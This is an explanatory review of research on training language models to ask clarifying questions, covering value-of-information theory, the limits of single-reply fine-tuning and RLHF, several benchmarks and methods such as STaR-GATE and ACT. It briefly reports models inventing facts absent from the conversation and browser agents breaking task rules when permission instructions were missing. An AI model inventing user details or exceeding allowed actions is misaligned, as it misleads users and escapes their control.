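# Training dialogue agents to ask clarifying questions with multi-turn reinforcement learning

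## What makes a clarifying question worth asking?

An assistant asks a clarifying question to get information it needs from the user before it answers or acts. A pharmacist does the same when asking about allergies before handing over a medicine. Conversational software needs this skill because people rarely put everything relevant into their first message. One way to teach it is to have a language model practise whole conversations and reward it for how they turn out. This training needs a standard for judging questions, which decision theory provides.

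Suppose a fitness adviser can ask a stranger a few questions before recommending one kind of exercise. The adviser does not know the stranger's age, job, injuries, budget or temperament. Some of these facts determine the right recommendation, but most do not. This example simplifies a training task from *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which 5 of the 20 facts about each invented user determine the best exercise.

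Each such fact is a user attribute. A user type is a group of users who are equivalent for the task, which here means that the same exercise is best for all of them. Two people can differ in nearly every attribute and still belong to the same type. The turn budget is the number of exchanges allowed before the adviser must answer. With a budget of three, a wasted question not only takes a few seconds but also uses a turn the adviser could have spent on a better question.

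If the adviser is a language model, the model is the policy, meaning the rule that picks the next message given the conversation so far. At every turn, it has to choose between messages such as asking about a bad knee and recommending rowing. Training with real people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user and answers from a hidden profile. For example, *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) trains a simulator on people's written answers to reply to clarifying questions, given a description of what the user wants.

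Three kinds of training are common in this field. Single-turn supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce a good next reply to a given prompt, without considering what the user might say afterwards. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces messages, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce the messages that scored well. Multi-turn RL does this over a whole conversation, so an opening question can be rewarded for a good recommendation three turns later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model trained to predict the preferences of people or of a judge model. Wan and colleagues object that the usual form of RLHF applies one reward function to everybody and so averages over users who want different things.

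### The value of information

Suppose half of an adviser's users are extroverts, who need a team sport, and half are introverts, who need solo running. A right recommendation gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The adviser's belief is a probability distribution over user types given the conversation so far. It starts at fifty-fifty, so either recommendation has an expected reward of 0.5.

Write $b(u)$ for the probability of type $u$ and $R(a,u)$ for the payoff of recommending $a$ to that type. The best choice under the belief $b$ then has the expected payoff

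$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_u b(u)\,R(a,u).$$

An answer $x$ to the question $q$ changes the belief to $b_x$. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice after the answer, minus the payoff of the best choice now:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_x P(x \mid q)\,V(b_x) - V(b).$$

An adviser should ask a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* illustrates the rule with a clairvoyant who charges 100 dollars to reveal which way stock prices will move. Paying makes sense only for someone who expects the tip to earn them more than 100 dollars.

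Suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.1. If the adviser asks about personality, either answer identifies the right exercise, and the expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 1. The value of information is 0.5, and the net gain is 0.4. If the adviser instead asks about occupation, and there are 16 equally likely occupations with no bearing on the right exercise, the stranger's reply doesn't change the odds between team sport and running. The expected payoff stays at 0.5 before the penalty, so the net loss is 0.1.

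Leaving aside the burden of asking, the value of information is never negative, since the assistant can always ignore what it hears. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give the formal argument in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The expected payoff of any fixed recommendation is linear in the assistant's belief, so the maximum over recommendations is convex. The updated beliefs average out to the current one, so by Jensen's inequality, choosing after the answer is at least as good on average as choosing before it. The value is zero exactly when the answer cannot affect the decision, as *Uncertainty and Denial*, a paper on how people value information, also notes. A question is therefore irrelevant if none of its possible answers would change what the assistant should do.

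A recommendation can also provide information if the user is free to object. Suppose a stranger who gets the wrong recommendation complains, which lowers the reward by 0.1, and the adviser then gives the right one. Recommending at once now earns 1 or 0.9 with equal probability, an average of 0.95, while asking about personality first always earns 0.9. The question, which was worth asking in the earlier example, is no longer worth asking unless a complaint lowers the reward by more than 0.2. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise earlier work on clarification for leaving out the possibility of learning from objections.

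### Learning about the person and learning what the task needs

A rival measure of a question's worth is information gain, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. With entropy $H(b) = -\sum_u b(u)\log_2 b(u)$ as the measure of uncertainty, it is

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_x P(x \mid q)\,H(b_x),$$

in bits. *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* works an example from the game of Twenty Questions. Among 15 animals, 5 of which fly, "Can this animal fly?" is worth about 0.9 bits. In that game information gain is a sensible guide, because identifying the animal is the whole task.

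The fitness adviser has a different task. Asking about the stranger's personality, which has two equally likely values, yields 1 bit of information, while asking about occupation, which has sixteen, yields 4 bits. An adviser that tries to learn as much as possible about the stranger will therefore ask about occupation first, even though personality settles the recommendation and occupation has no effect on it.

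Part of the problem is which uncertainty is measured. Asking about the stranger's occupation yields 4 bits about their profile but none about their type. Measuring information gain only over user types helps a great deal, but a question can still provide information without being useful. Suppose the adviser is already 80 percent sure that the stranger is an extrovert, and asking about parties would move this to 90 or 70 percent with equal chance. The answer would provide about 0.05 bits about the type but would be worth nothing, because a team sport remains the best choice either way.

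A question that yields little information can still be well worth asking when a bad recommendation would do serious harm. Suppose the adviser knows that the stranger is an extrovert, and one extrovert in twenty has a bad knee, for which a team sport does harm worth −10 and swimming is worth 1. Asking about knees yields only 0.29 bits, but it raises the expected payoff from 0.45 to 1, a larger improvement than the full bit about personality brought. Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, used computer optimisation to find environments in which searching for accuracy conflicts strongly with searching for payoff, and then studied how people search in them. *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* reports that people also seek information they cannot use, apparently for its own sake.

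Information gain can, however, identify useful questions that value of information misses when it considers only one question at a time. Suppose a team sport suits only people who are both outdoorsy and extroverted (a rule that Wan and colleagues mention for their own task), and everyone else should run alone. Each trait occurs independently in half of all strangers. Recommending running immediately earns an expected reward of 0.75. If the adviser may ask only about extroversion, the expected reward is still 0.75, because running is right for all introverts but only half of extroverts, so the question has zero value on its own. But an adviser who then asks extroverts whether they like the outdoors is always right. The average penalty for asking questions is 0.15, leaving a net gain of 0.1 over recommending running immediately. The first question has an information gain over types of 0.31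 bits, so choosing by information gain would favor asking it. Value of information gets this case right only if it includes the questions that may follow, which is one reason to train on whole conversations.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. It applies when asking carries no penalty, acting reveals nothing, and a reward for certainty alone (the logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth) replaces the task reward. They also compared the two in practice. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. At each turn, a language model lists hypotheses about what the user wants, simulates the user's answers to several candidate questions, and estimates how good its own reply would be afterwards. It asks only if that estimate, minus a penalty for reading and writing the messages, is higher than the estimate for replying now. A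 variant called REIGN follows the same procedure but aims to increase certainty.

In a test on ambiguous factual questions with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.553 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. REIGN asked up to 9 and never passed 0.54. When the simulated user could also correct a wrong answer, REIGN scored slightly higher than REVOIR, 0.58 against 0.57, but it used 6.9 questions and corrections to REVOIR's 3.6. So reasoning about value mostly reduced the number of questions, and improved the answers much less. A second test, on household tasks for users with hidden preferences, had a similar result: REVOIR without example users satisfied about as many preferences as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. The users in both tests were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can make the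 mistake about extroverts and the outdoors. Besides being computed at each turn as a rule, the value of information can serve as a training signal.

### From ranking questions to training language models

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied the idea to clarifying questions before today's chatbots existed. Their example is a forum post by someone who needs help with environment variables on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. A helper might ask which version of Ubuntu the poster has, or what make of wifi card. Like the stranger's occupation, the make of the wifi card would be new information but wouldn't help. A third possible question, whether the poster runs one exact version on one type of processor, is relevant but too specific, since a "no" would rule out very little.

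Their model scores a question $q$ about a post $p$ by

$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q \mid p) = \sum_a P(a \mid p,q)\,U(p+a),$$

where $a$ runs over possible answers and $U$ estimates how complete the post would be with the answer added. EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. Nothing is subtracted for the post as it stands, and for ranking nothing needs to be, because that term is the same for every candidate. The price is that the formula can pick the best question but cannot tell whether any question is worth asking.

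To train their model, Rao and Daumé collected about 77,000 posts from the StackExchange forums, each with a reader's question and the answer to it. They then had technical experts judge ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts, with two experts per post. In 27.7 percent of cases, the model's first choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best, compared with 25.2 percent for a similar network without the expected-value structure and 17.5 percent for chance. The model's advantage over the similar network was modest, and when the question originally asked was removed from the candidates, the differences between the neural models were not statistically significant. The experts agreed poorly on the single best question, but quite well on which ones were acceptable.

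In conversational search, two people can enter the query "dinosaur" and want entirely different things, and a system that speaks its reply can offer only one or two results. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) introduced Qulac, a collection of more than 10,000 question-answer pairs in which crowdworkers answered clarifying questions on behalf of users with differing needs. Without a clarifying question, the top search result was relevant 18.4 percent of the time. The best available question raised this to 38.2 percent, while the worst lowered it to 14.5 percent. Questions chosen by a trained selector raised it to about 27 percent.

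A question can do harm even though, in theory, the value of information is never negative. The theorem concerns averages over possible answers, while these best and worst cases were picked with the answers already known. It also assumes that the recipient makes the best use of the information. The search engine in this experiment mixed the words of the question and the answer into the query, so an unhelpful exchange could lower the ranking of good results. A language model can make the same mistake by giving too much weight to a stray remark about someone's job.

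*Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) describes ClariQ, a larger collection that made deciding whether to ask at all a separate task. Annotators graded each request from 1 to 4 by how much it needed clarification. "What is average charitable donation?" got a 1 and "I'm looking for information on worm" got a 4. These labels roughly supply what the ranking formula left out, a judgement of how well the assistant could do by answering straight away, but they don't account for who is asking.

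In *Interactive Question Clarification in Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a customer-service system to answer a vague request, such as "How to apply", with six short labels from which the customer picks one. The reward is the sum of a term for how many of the plausible intentions the labels cover and an information-gain term for how well they distinguish those intentions. Information gain is fairly safe to reward here because it measures only uncertainty about what the customer wants done, so the system has no reason to offer labels about unrelated matters such as the customer's hobbies.

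*CIRCLE* (Erbacher and Soulier, 2023) came closer to current methods. It used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-2 to suggest clearer versions of a search query, then reinforcement learning to make the suggestions more varied. In testing, a simulated user chose among the suggestions over several turns. However, the reward was calculated separately for each set of suggestions and did not depend on how the conversation continued. Erbacher and Soulier left training a policy for the whole conversation to future work because they expected the reward to be very sparse and the training harder.

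## Why do models trained on single replies guess instead of asking?

Someone who asks a chatbot "What exercise should I take up?" will often get a recommendation straight away, without the chatbot having any information about their health or temperament. This is partly because the usual training methods, supervised fine-tuning and the common form of RLHF, optimize one reply at a time, while a clarifying question helps only after the user has answered it.

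### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

SFT starts from a collection $D$ of demonstrations. Each consists of a conversation so far, $h$, and the reply $y$ that somebody wrote next. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the log-probability of the demonstrated replies,

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(h,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{i}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid h, y_{<i})\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $y_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. Suppose $y$ is the question "Do you like company when you exercise?" The user's answer comes after $y$, so it appears nowhere in the term for that question. If someone replaced the answer with gibberish, training would reinforce the question exactly as strongly. In a longer transcript the answer does form part of $h$ for the next reply, where it helps the model learn what to recommend to an extrovert.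 But this gives the question no credit for having brought the answer out.

The expected payoff of asking does depend on the answer. Write $a(h,q,x)$ for the recommendation that the model makes after asking $q$ and hearing $x$, and $c$ for the penalty for asking. Then

$$Q(h,q)=\sum_u b(u)\sum_x P(x\mid q,u)\,R\big(a(h,q,x),u\big)-c.$$

Half of the fitness adviser's users are extroverts and half are introverts. With a penalty of 0.1, asking about personality has an expected reward of 0.9, while asking about occupation has an expected reward of 0.4. The SFT objective, however, weights each question only by how often it occurs in the demonstrations.

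Suppose personal trainers wrote the demonstrations, and each trainer already knew the client. The text then repeats the same request, followed by "join a team" for extroverts and "run alone" for introverts, but never by a question. Because the text leaves out what the trainers knew about their clients, the model learns to guess. The log-probability is highest when the model gives each reply as often as the trainers did. With equal numbers of both types, it is right half the time. If 80 percent of clients are extroverts, it recommends a team 80 percent of the time and is right with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Recommending a team to everybody would be right more often (0.8), and asking first would score 0.9 even after the penalty.

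### A rater sees only the first reply

RLHF adds a judgement of quality, but usually of a single reply. Raters read a conversation and choose the better of two candidate replies. A reward model $r$ then learns to predict their choices, typically through

$$P(y_A \text{ beats } y_B \mid h)=\sigma\big(r(h,y_A)-r(h,y_B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and $r$ serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that raters in this position can hardly judge how useful a question is. They suspect that raters prefer a complete answer that presumes too much to a question that looks incomplete.

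Suppose half the raters are extroverts and half are introverts, and each compares "join a team" with the question about company. If they judge only the replies they see, extroverts pick the recommendation, while introverts pick at random because neither reply is useful to them yet. The recommendation wins 75 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher than the question by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Training then makes the policy less likely to ask the question, even though asking it would have raised the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.9.

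If raters could foresee the rest of the conversation, $r(h,q)$ could match $Q(h,q)$, and training on single replies would favour the right question. But they would have to imagine both the user's answer and how the model would use it.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well single-reply judgements can rank questions. They fine-tuned three small models to ask questions, drew six candidates for each query, and ranked them with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. They then trained each model towards the higher-ranked questions. F1, which combines the share of expected answers a system finds with the share of its answers that are right, rose from 25.9 to 28.3 for Llama 2 and from 28.8 to 29.5 for Gemma, but fell from 31.5 to 30.9 for Llama 3. The judgements evidently helped to identify useful questions, but not reliably. The experiment compared questions only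 with other questions, so it doesn't show how strongly raters favour answers over questions.

### Copying a question without the reason for it

SFT can teach a model to ask clarifying questions if its training data contain them. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write clarifying questions for thousands of search queries and fine-tuned the same three models on them. The models then asked a question every time, and a second model gave the final answer after a simulated user replied. F1 was higher than for models fine-tuned to answer directly, rising from 21.1 to 25.9 for Llama 2, from 24.8 to 31.5 for Llama 3 and from 21.1 to 28.8 for Gemma. Some of this gain must come from the extra reply, since the simulated user had access to the answer its reply was supposed to lead to.

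Training the models to judge when to ask was harder. When the training data mixed questions with direct answers, the three models asked in roughly 12, 40 and 43 percent of cases. Llama 3 still did better than its direct-answer version, but Llama 2 gained almost nothing, and Gemma scored slightly worse than if it had never asked.

A demonstration shows which question someone asked, but not what that person did and didn't know. A personal trainer who meets a client can see that she is young and walks without a limp, so he asks only whether she likes exercising with other people. None of what he saw is in the transcript. A model that copies his question may then recommend basketball to someone with a bad knee. The model may also copy a question that the demonstrator needed to ask, even though it already has the answer.

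Zhang and colleagues tested whether the source of uncertainty matters by building two sets of clarifying questions. GPT-4 wrote one set to distinguish between the different answers that human annotators had found for a query, and the other to distinguish between the different answers that Llama 2 gave when sampled repeatedly. After the same further training, Llama 2 reached an F1 of 28.3 with the questions based on its own answers and 25.9 with those based on human answers. The advantage was smaller for Llama 3 (36.4 against 34.9) and Gemma (32.9 against 32.3), whose uncertainties the Llama 2 samples would match less closely. This is what we would expect if questions work best when they address the model's own uncertainty, although the differences are small and using both sets gave the best results.

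### How models behave without special training

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification, even when they can recognise the ambiguity. The study tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, in the way that "Who played Annie?" depends on which film one means. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When the models were asked to answer the same questions, typically over 95 percent of replies contained an answer, and at most about 5 percent contained a clarifying question. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap. The request for an answer may have discouraged clarifying questions, and many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgements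 reflected a tendency to say yes. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards whatever raters find helpful, but they did not test this by varying the training.

Models ask far more often when a test makes them choose between asking and answering. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report", and continues each with six kinds of simulated user. One kind gives precise information and another refuses to say more, and the assistant should answer after either reply. The other four give vague, off-topic, self-contradictory or factually wrong replies, which generally call for another question. In the resulting 6,120 dialogues, each two or three turns long, the model had to choose whether to ask or answer at every turn.

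The ten models included GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. Their average accuracy across the six kinds of user ranged from 57.9 percent for the smaller Qwen 2.5 model to 77.1 percent for the larger Llama 3.1. All ten did worse at the third turn than at the first. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 77.7 to 55.9 percent, o3's from 71.8 to 41.4, and the smaller Qwen's from 87.4 to 20.9. Only the four unhelpful kinds of user remain at the third turn, so in most of these errors the model answered too early.

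Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, but their results also show models asking too much. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly went ahead with an answer only 14.5 percent of the time when the user had refused to clarify, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 36.8 percent of the time when the user had given precise information. Some of those extra questions may have been reasonable, since one precise detail rarely settles what should go into a report. Luo and colleagues based the correct action on the type of user and did not list the facts each request needed.

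In open-ended conversation, guessing often takes the form of a long list of advice. *InfoQuest* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 vague opening messages, each with two possible backgrounds, making 1,000 scenarios. In one, an international student asks how to meet people who would understand their situation, without saying what it is. The student's busy timetable, small budget and difficulties with the language stay hidden unless they come up in conversation. The simulated user reveals at most one fact per message. After each assistant reply, a judge model checks five yes-or-no items, and the conversation ends when all five are met or after ten turns.

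Twelve models, or versions of models, met an average of 3.56 to 4.39 of the five items, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring highest and Llama 3.1 8B lowest. They took 8.0 to 9.2 turns, although asking one well-aimed question per item would take about five. The most common failure was to offer generic bullet points instead of asking about the user's situation, as GPT-4o-mini did with the student. The scores are a poor measure of asking, because some items concern the advice (for instance, whether the assistant identified campus resources) and the simulated user gives hints after two unproductive turns. A model can therefore score well by listing enough suggestions until the user corrects it.

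Newer models vary widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions per model on incomplete office tasks, in which the model always had a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through its actions, when it might already have based a good deal of work on a guess.

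*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 computer tasks with some of the instructions blurred or removed. When the missing or unclear instructions concerned what the agent was allowed to do, task completion was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73 points. Where a rule was missing, the agent may have had no sign that there was anything to ask about. The rate of asking also varied more with the harness, the software that manages a model's context and tools, than with the model. So training on single replies can only partly explain how a finished product behaves.

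### Asking more and asking well

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models given only instructions to ask either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in writing tasks from 25 professional fields. They hid the recommended procedure and the required format from the model, but let it ask up to five questions of a simulated user who could see both. The prompt warned against dwelling on details already given, yet the untrained models mostly asked generic questions or asked about what was already in the brief. For example, when the brief for a maths lesson plan set out a curriculum of addition and subtraction, o3-mini asked whether to focus on addition and subtraction, basic geometry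 or something else.

Even such questions raised the share of requirements that GPT-4o's finished texts met in the humanities from 40 to 57 percent, with smaller gains in social science and technology. But fine-tuning on invented dialogues lowered GPT-4o's overall score from 0.51 to 0.47 and that of a small Qwen model from 0.50 to 0.46. The language model that wrote those dialogues had access to the hidden information, so its questions did not come from uncertainty, which may be why they were poor examples to copy.

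Asking more questions doesn't necessarily mean asking better ones. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five turns to ask a cooperative simulated user what an ambiguous question meant. K2-Think V2 used 4.1 turns on average and identified the meaning 74 percent of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 1.4 and identified it 84 percent of the time. K2-V2 almost never asked and identified it only 39 percent of the time. These models differ in much more than how often they ask, so a fairer test would vary how much a single model asks.

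*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test with agents that operate a web browser. Some of its 74 tasks involve finding information, and others involve taking actions such as making a booking. Each request comes once in its original wording and once from each of four invented people, played by GPT-5.6-terra, who may leave things out or add conditions. The agent never sees their profiles but can ask up to five questions.

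Most omissions occurred in the information tasks, where only two of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra (23.0 percent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 percent), asked the simulated users anything in more than 5 percent of runs. In the action tasks, the rates ranged from 2.8 percent for Grok 4.6 to 53.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but many of the questions only asked for approval from users who had asked to review the work. Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out, 53 percent were about one the user had already stated, and 23 percent were not about a requirement.

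The researchers then reran GPT-6 Astra on the same opening requests, but required it to ask at least one question before acting. Task completion is the share of the original task's requirements that the agent met.

| Requests | Runs | Runs with a question | Task completion | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, original wording | 38 | 21% → 100% | 0.762 → 0.776 | +0.013 (−0.030 to +0.054) |
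| Information, invented people | 152 | 23% → 100% | 0.582 → 0.549 | −0.032 (−0.065 to +0.001) |
| Action, original wording | 36 | 25% → 100% | 0.583 → 0.472 | −0.111 (−0.250 to 0.000) |
| Action, invented people | 144 | 53% → 100% | 0.278 → 0.285 | +0.007 (−0.042 to +0.056) |
| All invented people | 296 | 38% → 100% | 0.434 → 0.421 | −0.013 (−0.042 to +0.018) |

Every interval includes zero, although the one for action tasks in the original wording barely does, so the test doesn't establish that forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask questions did harm. But it does make an improvement of more than about 0.02 unlikely for the invented people as a whole. Their requests had scored 0.241 below the original wording in the main experiment, so forcing the model to ask recovered little or none of that loss.

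Better questions might still have worked. In the main experiment, only 15 percent of GPT-6 Astra's questions were about something the user had left out. The simulated user was also unreliable. Across the nine models, 78 percent of its answers added details that were not in the task. Five action runs with the original wording went from success to failure because the agent followed a new condition in the user's reply, such as a year that did not match the website's data.

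Asking questions also could not have prevented most of the drop in scores. Among the nine models' runs that scored lower than with the original wording, only 17 percent lost points solely because of requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60 percent, the agent used what the user said and still got something wrong. The experiment varied how often one model asked questions. Measuring the benefit of asking well would require keeping the number of questions fixed and varying their content.

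## Can supervised fine-tuning teach questions if the later turns are simulated?

Fine-tuning on single replies doesn't distinguish useful questions from useless ones, because the user's answer comes after the reply and so isn't considered. A simulated user can answer the question and continue the conversation to its end, and the model can then be fine-tuned on the questions that led to a good result. The training step can still be SFT, since the simulation only changes which messages the model learns from.

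### STaR-GATE

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) trained a model this way using two others. The policy, called the Questioner, is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The Roleplayer, a larger Mixtral model, plays a user with a hidden persona. The Oracle, GPT-4, reads the persona and writes an ideal answer to the user's request. One invented user, Zara, is an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes who asks how to prepare for a job interview.

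The data combine 550 everyday requests with 110 personas. Two training sets each pair 250 requests with 50 personas, and a test set pairs 50 requests with 10 personas, which makes 25,500 combinations. The rounds of training alternate between the two training sets, and each round has four steps:

1. For every pair of request and persona, the Questioner holds ten conversations with the Roleplayer, asking up to three questions in each.
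2. Each conversation gets a score, $\log p_0(g \mid t, s)$. This is the log-probability that the original Questioner $p_0$ assigns to the Oracle's answer $g$, given the request $t$ and the conversation $s$. Only the best of the ten stays in the training data.
3. The latest Questioner adds its own final answer to each remaining conversation.
4. Training starts again from the original model and fine-tunes it on the questions and final answers. The Roleplayer's replies serve only as context, so the model does not learn to imitate them.

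Before any questions are asked, the ideal answer has the same log-probability in all ten conversations, so the winning conversation is the one that raised it most. The score therefore measures how much information a conversation provides about the right answer rather than about the user.

Selection can quickly make a rare behavior common. Suppose the fitness adviser asks one question per conversation, and it is the useful one about company only 1 percent of the time. About 10 percent of batches of ten conversations will contain the useful question. If that question always scores highest in its batch and the model copies the selected questions at the rate they occur, the adviser will ask it about 10 percent of the time after one round, 63 percent after two and nearly always after three. Selection can't work if the original model never asks a question, because there are no questions to select.

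After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72 percent of test tasks. With other models as the Roleplayer, the win rate peaked at 65 and 62 percent. When a small Llama 3 model filled all three roles, the win rate was 65 percent after one round, compared with 66 percent when GPT-4 was the Oracle. The method may therefore not need a much stronger model to write the ideal answers.

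Andukuri and colleagues included final answers in the training because a model trained only on questions may forget how to answer. When they left the answers out, the win rate fell from round to round, and the model responded to Zara's request for advice with more questions. When they trained on the Oracle's answers, which draw on facts that never came up in the conversation, the model learned to make such facts up. For instance, it advised Zara to practise her interview on her pet python, Nimbus. The win rate fell at first and then settled at about 50 percent, no better than the original model.

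Better questions may explain only a small part of the 72 percent. When the original model wrote the final answers in both conditions, the trained model's questions won 57 percent of comparisons after two rounds and 50 percent after three. Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning to use what the user had said.

The score can also reward irrelevant questions. The Oracle's advice to Zara mentions that sailing calms her and compares unexpected interview questions to the mysterious letters she has been receiving. Asking about her hobbies makes this advice more probable, although her hobbies hardly affect how she should prepare. The test may have the same bias, since GPT-4 had to pick the answer "more aligned with the user's background and preferences". The model also did not learn when to stop asking, because the training program set the length of each conversation at random.

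### Preferences that wait for the user's answer

The same year, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to preference labels. Their trained simulator plays one user for each answer that human annotators found for an ambiguous query. Each user replies to each candidate question, and a second model then gives a final answer. A question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins ties, so that the model does not learn to ask needlessly.

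Single-reply ratings for the fitness adviser favoured "join a team" over the question about company. Judging each reply by the turns that follow reverses this, because the question leads to the right exercise for every user, while the recommendation suits only half. If all users were extroverts, both replies would lead to the right exercise, and the recommendation would rightly win the tie.

Zhang and colleagues turned the rankings into pairs and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it minimises

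$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid h)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to it. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

They compared three ways of ranking the same six candidate questions per query. The table gives the F1 score of the final answers.

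| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Ranking by a single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Ranking by the likelihood of the right answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Ranking by the share of users answered correctly | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead to the final answer improved on the reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Ranking by likelihood, which resembles STaR-GATE's score, did worse than counting correct answers, though only slightly for Llama 3. This suggests that it is better to reward the result itself when a program can check it.

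The method was less successful at teaching when to ask. Llama 2, trained to choose between asking and answering, asked in 56 percent of cases and reached an F1 of 24.3. Asking at random equally often gave an F1 of 23.4. The experiment also allowed only one question, so the model could not learn to ask a question that is useful because of the question that follows it, such as asking about extroversion before asking about the outdoors.

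### Contrasting asking with answering

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), which focuses training on the choice between asking and answering. For example, someone looking at a company's accounts might ask, "What is the recorded investment for Americas?" If the accounts list both leases and loans, the assistant should ask which one the person means. ACT starts with pairs of replies. When a request is ambiguous, the preferred reply is a clarifying question from a human-written dialogue, and the rejected reply is a direct answer by Gemini Ultra. When the request is clear, an answer is preferred and a clarifying question is rejected.

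During training, the current model writes a reply to the same request. If it answers when it should have asked, or asks when it should have answered, its reply becomes the new rejected one. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user responds to any question, and the conversation continues until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange then becomes the preferred reply if the answer is right and the rejected reply if it is wrong. A DPO step then updates the model.

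With only 50 training conversations about financial tables, ACT raised the F1 for choosing between asking and answering from 69.0 under SFT to 82.2. The quality of answers given after a clarifying question rose from 43.5 to 57.2, but answer quality across all conversations rose only from 61.3 to 61.9.

ACT's advantage over SFT was largest when data were scarce. On ambiguous database requests, training on 50 conversations gave correct results 43.6 percent of the time with ACT and 21.9 percent with SFT. With 250 conversations, ACT added 1.3 points to SFT's 51.0 percent. Plain SFT on all 14,000 available conversations reached 63.1 percent. In a third task, answering questions about a passage of text, ACT gave better answers than SFT, but with 100 or more conversations it was no better at choosing when to ask. Annotators had often disagreed about which questions in that dataset were ambiguous.

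Chen and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using the 50 conversations about financial tables. DPO on the original pairs, with no replies from the current model, scored 40.5 on answers after a clarifying question, slightly below SFT. Adding the model's own replies raised the score to 50.1, and simulating the later turns to judge each question by how the conversation turned out raised it to 57.2, so both additions evidently helped.

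### When a fine-tuning loss is reinforcement learning

STaR-GATE uses the reward only to decide which conversations to keep, so a conversation that falls just short of the cutoff contributes no more to training than a very bad one. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps every conversation and weights it by its reward.

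Their derivation starts from the aim of RL, a high expected reward. Let $\tau$ be a whole conversation, $R(\tau)\ge 0$ its outcome reward, and $\pi_0$ the policy that produced the stored conversations. The expected reward of the model in training is

$$V(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right].$$

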